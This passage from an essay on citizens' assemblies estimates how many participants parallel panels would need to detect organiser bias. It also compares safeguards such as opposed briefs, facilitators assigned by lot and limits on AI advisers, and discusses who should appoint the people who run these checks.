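| Difference to detect | People per organiser, independent answers | People per organiser, groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,568 | 2,979 |
| 10 points | 392 | 745 |
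| 20 points | 98 | 186 |

Detecting a 10-point difference between two organisers would therefore take about 1,490 people, or the equivalent of 15 ordinary panels. An assembly of 100 is too small to test for bias by splitting in half. With 50 people on each side, in groups of ten, it would have only an 11 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point effect, and it would have an 80 per cent chance only if the true difference were about 39 points. If a council ran such a test and found no bias, the result would be almost no evidence that bias was absent.

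Even 745 may be too few. If all 100 members of a panel also hear the same speakers and meet in plenary sessions, they influence one another. A correlation of 0.02 across the panel would raise the requirement to about 1,170 people, or 12 panels, per organiser. But surveying people beforehand and adjusting for their earlier answers could reduce the number by about a third, if opinions before and after have a correlation of 0.6.

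At $200,000 for every 100 people, even the basic comparison would cost $3 million. No city would spend this on one road charge, but a national government or a research foundation might spend it to learn how much organisers usually matter. The funder would have to promise in advance to publish every panel's conclusion, since otherwise a politician could run several panels and quote the one she liked.

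A difference between panels shows that the organiser mattered, but not which organiser was slanted, and both could be honest. Agreement between panels is reassuring only about the choices the organisers made differently. If the council wrote the question for all of them, the experiment would not test the question's effect.

### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it restricts | Evidence | Main cost | How an organiser could evade it |
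|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several separate bodies | One party's control of question, experts and follow-up | 17 interviews and one replaced facilitator | Time and complexity | Work through the staff they all rely on |
| Citizen oversight juries | Officials' power to favour private interests | Argument and history | Another veto on reform | Narrow the cases or the standard of proof |
| Amendments and witnesses | Omitted options and evidence | Comparison of two climate assemblies | Programme time | Allow them too late, or supply weak witnesses |
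| Opposed briefs | Selective information | Short framing experiments | More preparation and reading | Choose two sides that share an omission |
| Facilitators assigned by lot | Placing persuasive facilitators where they matter most | Field experiments | Very little | Train them all the same way |
| Published records | Hidden edits and rejected alternatives | Researchers' use of assembly documents | Staff time and some privacy | Leave things out, or rely on nobody reading |
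| Limits on AI speed and length | Sheer volume of argument | Randomised experiment with individuals | Slower answers | Use more advisers or longer sessions |
| Minority veto over statements | Majority control of the wording | Proofs and simulations | More drafts and voting | Fill the pool with favourable drafts |
| Opposed AI advisers | One-sided advice | Experiments on factual questions | Time, and more to read | Pick two advisers that avoid the same issue |
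| Parallel panels | Hidden dependence on one organiser | Statistical theory | About 1,490 people for a 10-point test | Keep the same question, or publish selectively |

How directly a safeguard has been tested is a poor guide to how much a panel needs it. The speed limit has been tested in a randomised experiment, but it is irrelevant to a panel with no AI adviser. An early right to amend the question and call witnesses has weaker evidence, but it protects against omissions by both human and AI organisers. An ordinary panel of 100 could sensibly start with that right, opposed briefs, facilitators assigned by lot and a public record of the organiser's choices. Together these cost far less than parallel panels.

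Some safeguards also make others more effective. Advocates on opposing sides have a motive to read the public record, and members can see in it which witnesses the organiser turned down. By contrast, a council that adds a minority veto but keeps control of the drafting system may gain little except the appearance of fairness.

### Who appoints the people who run the safeguards

Adding checks does not help much if they all depend on the same people. Suppose three bodies each have an even chance of noticing a slanted list of experts. If they investigate independently, all three will miss the slant one time in eight. If they all rely on a summary from the secretariat that drew up the list, they will tend to miss it together, and could do so up to half the time.

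Choosing the checkers by lot prevents the organiser from picking her friends, and lotteries are simple enough for rivals to watch and trust. Bouricius would choose his Rules Council this way, possibly from people who have already served on another body, much as Ostbelgien chooses its Citizens' Council. But the Citizens' Council's members began with less experience than the Secretariat and had less time, and they handed over to it tasks the rules had given them. Members of such a body probably need proper pay, more than one meeting a month, and a researcher who does not work for the staff they supervise.

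It also helps if different people appoint different checkers. For the road-charging panel, groups on each side of the dispute could choose who writes the opposed briefs, and a university could draw lots in public to assign facilitators to tables. The members could choose an AI adviser from a list that the council did not compile. A lobby would then have to win over several appointers, even though none of them would be neutral about everything. The people they appoint would also need contracts and budgets that last until after the panel reports, since otherwise the council could dismiss or underfund anyone who found a problem.
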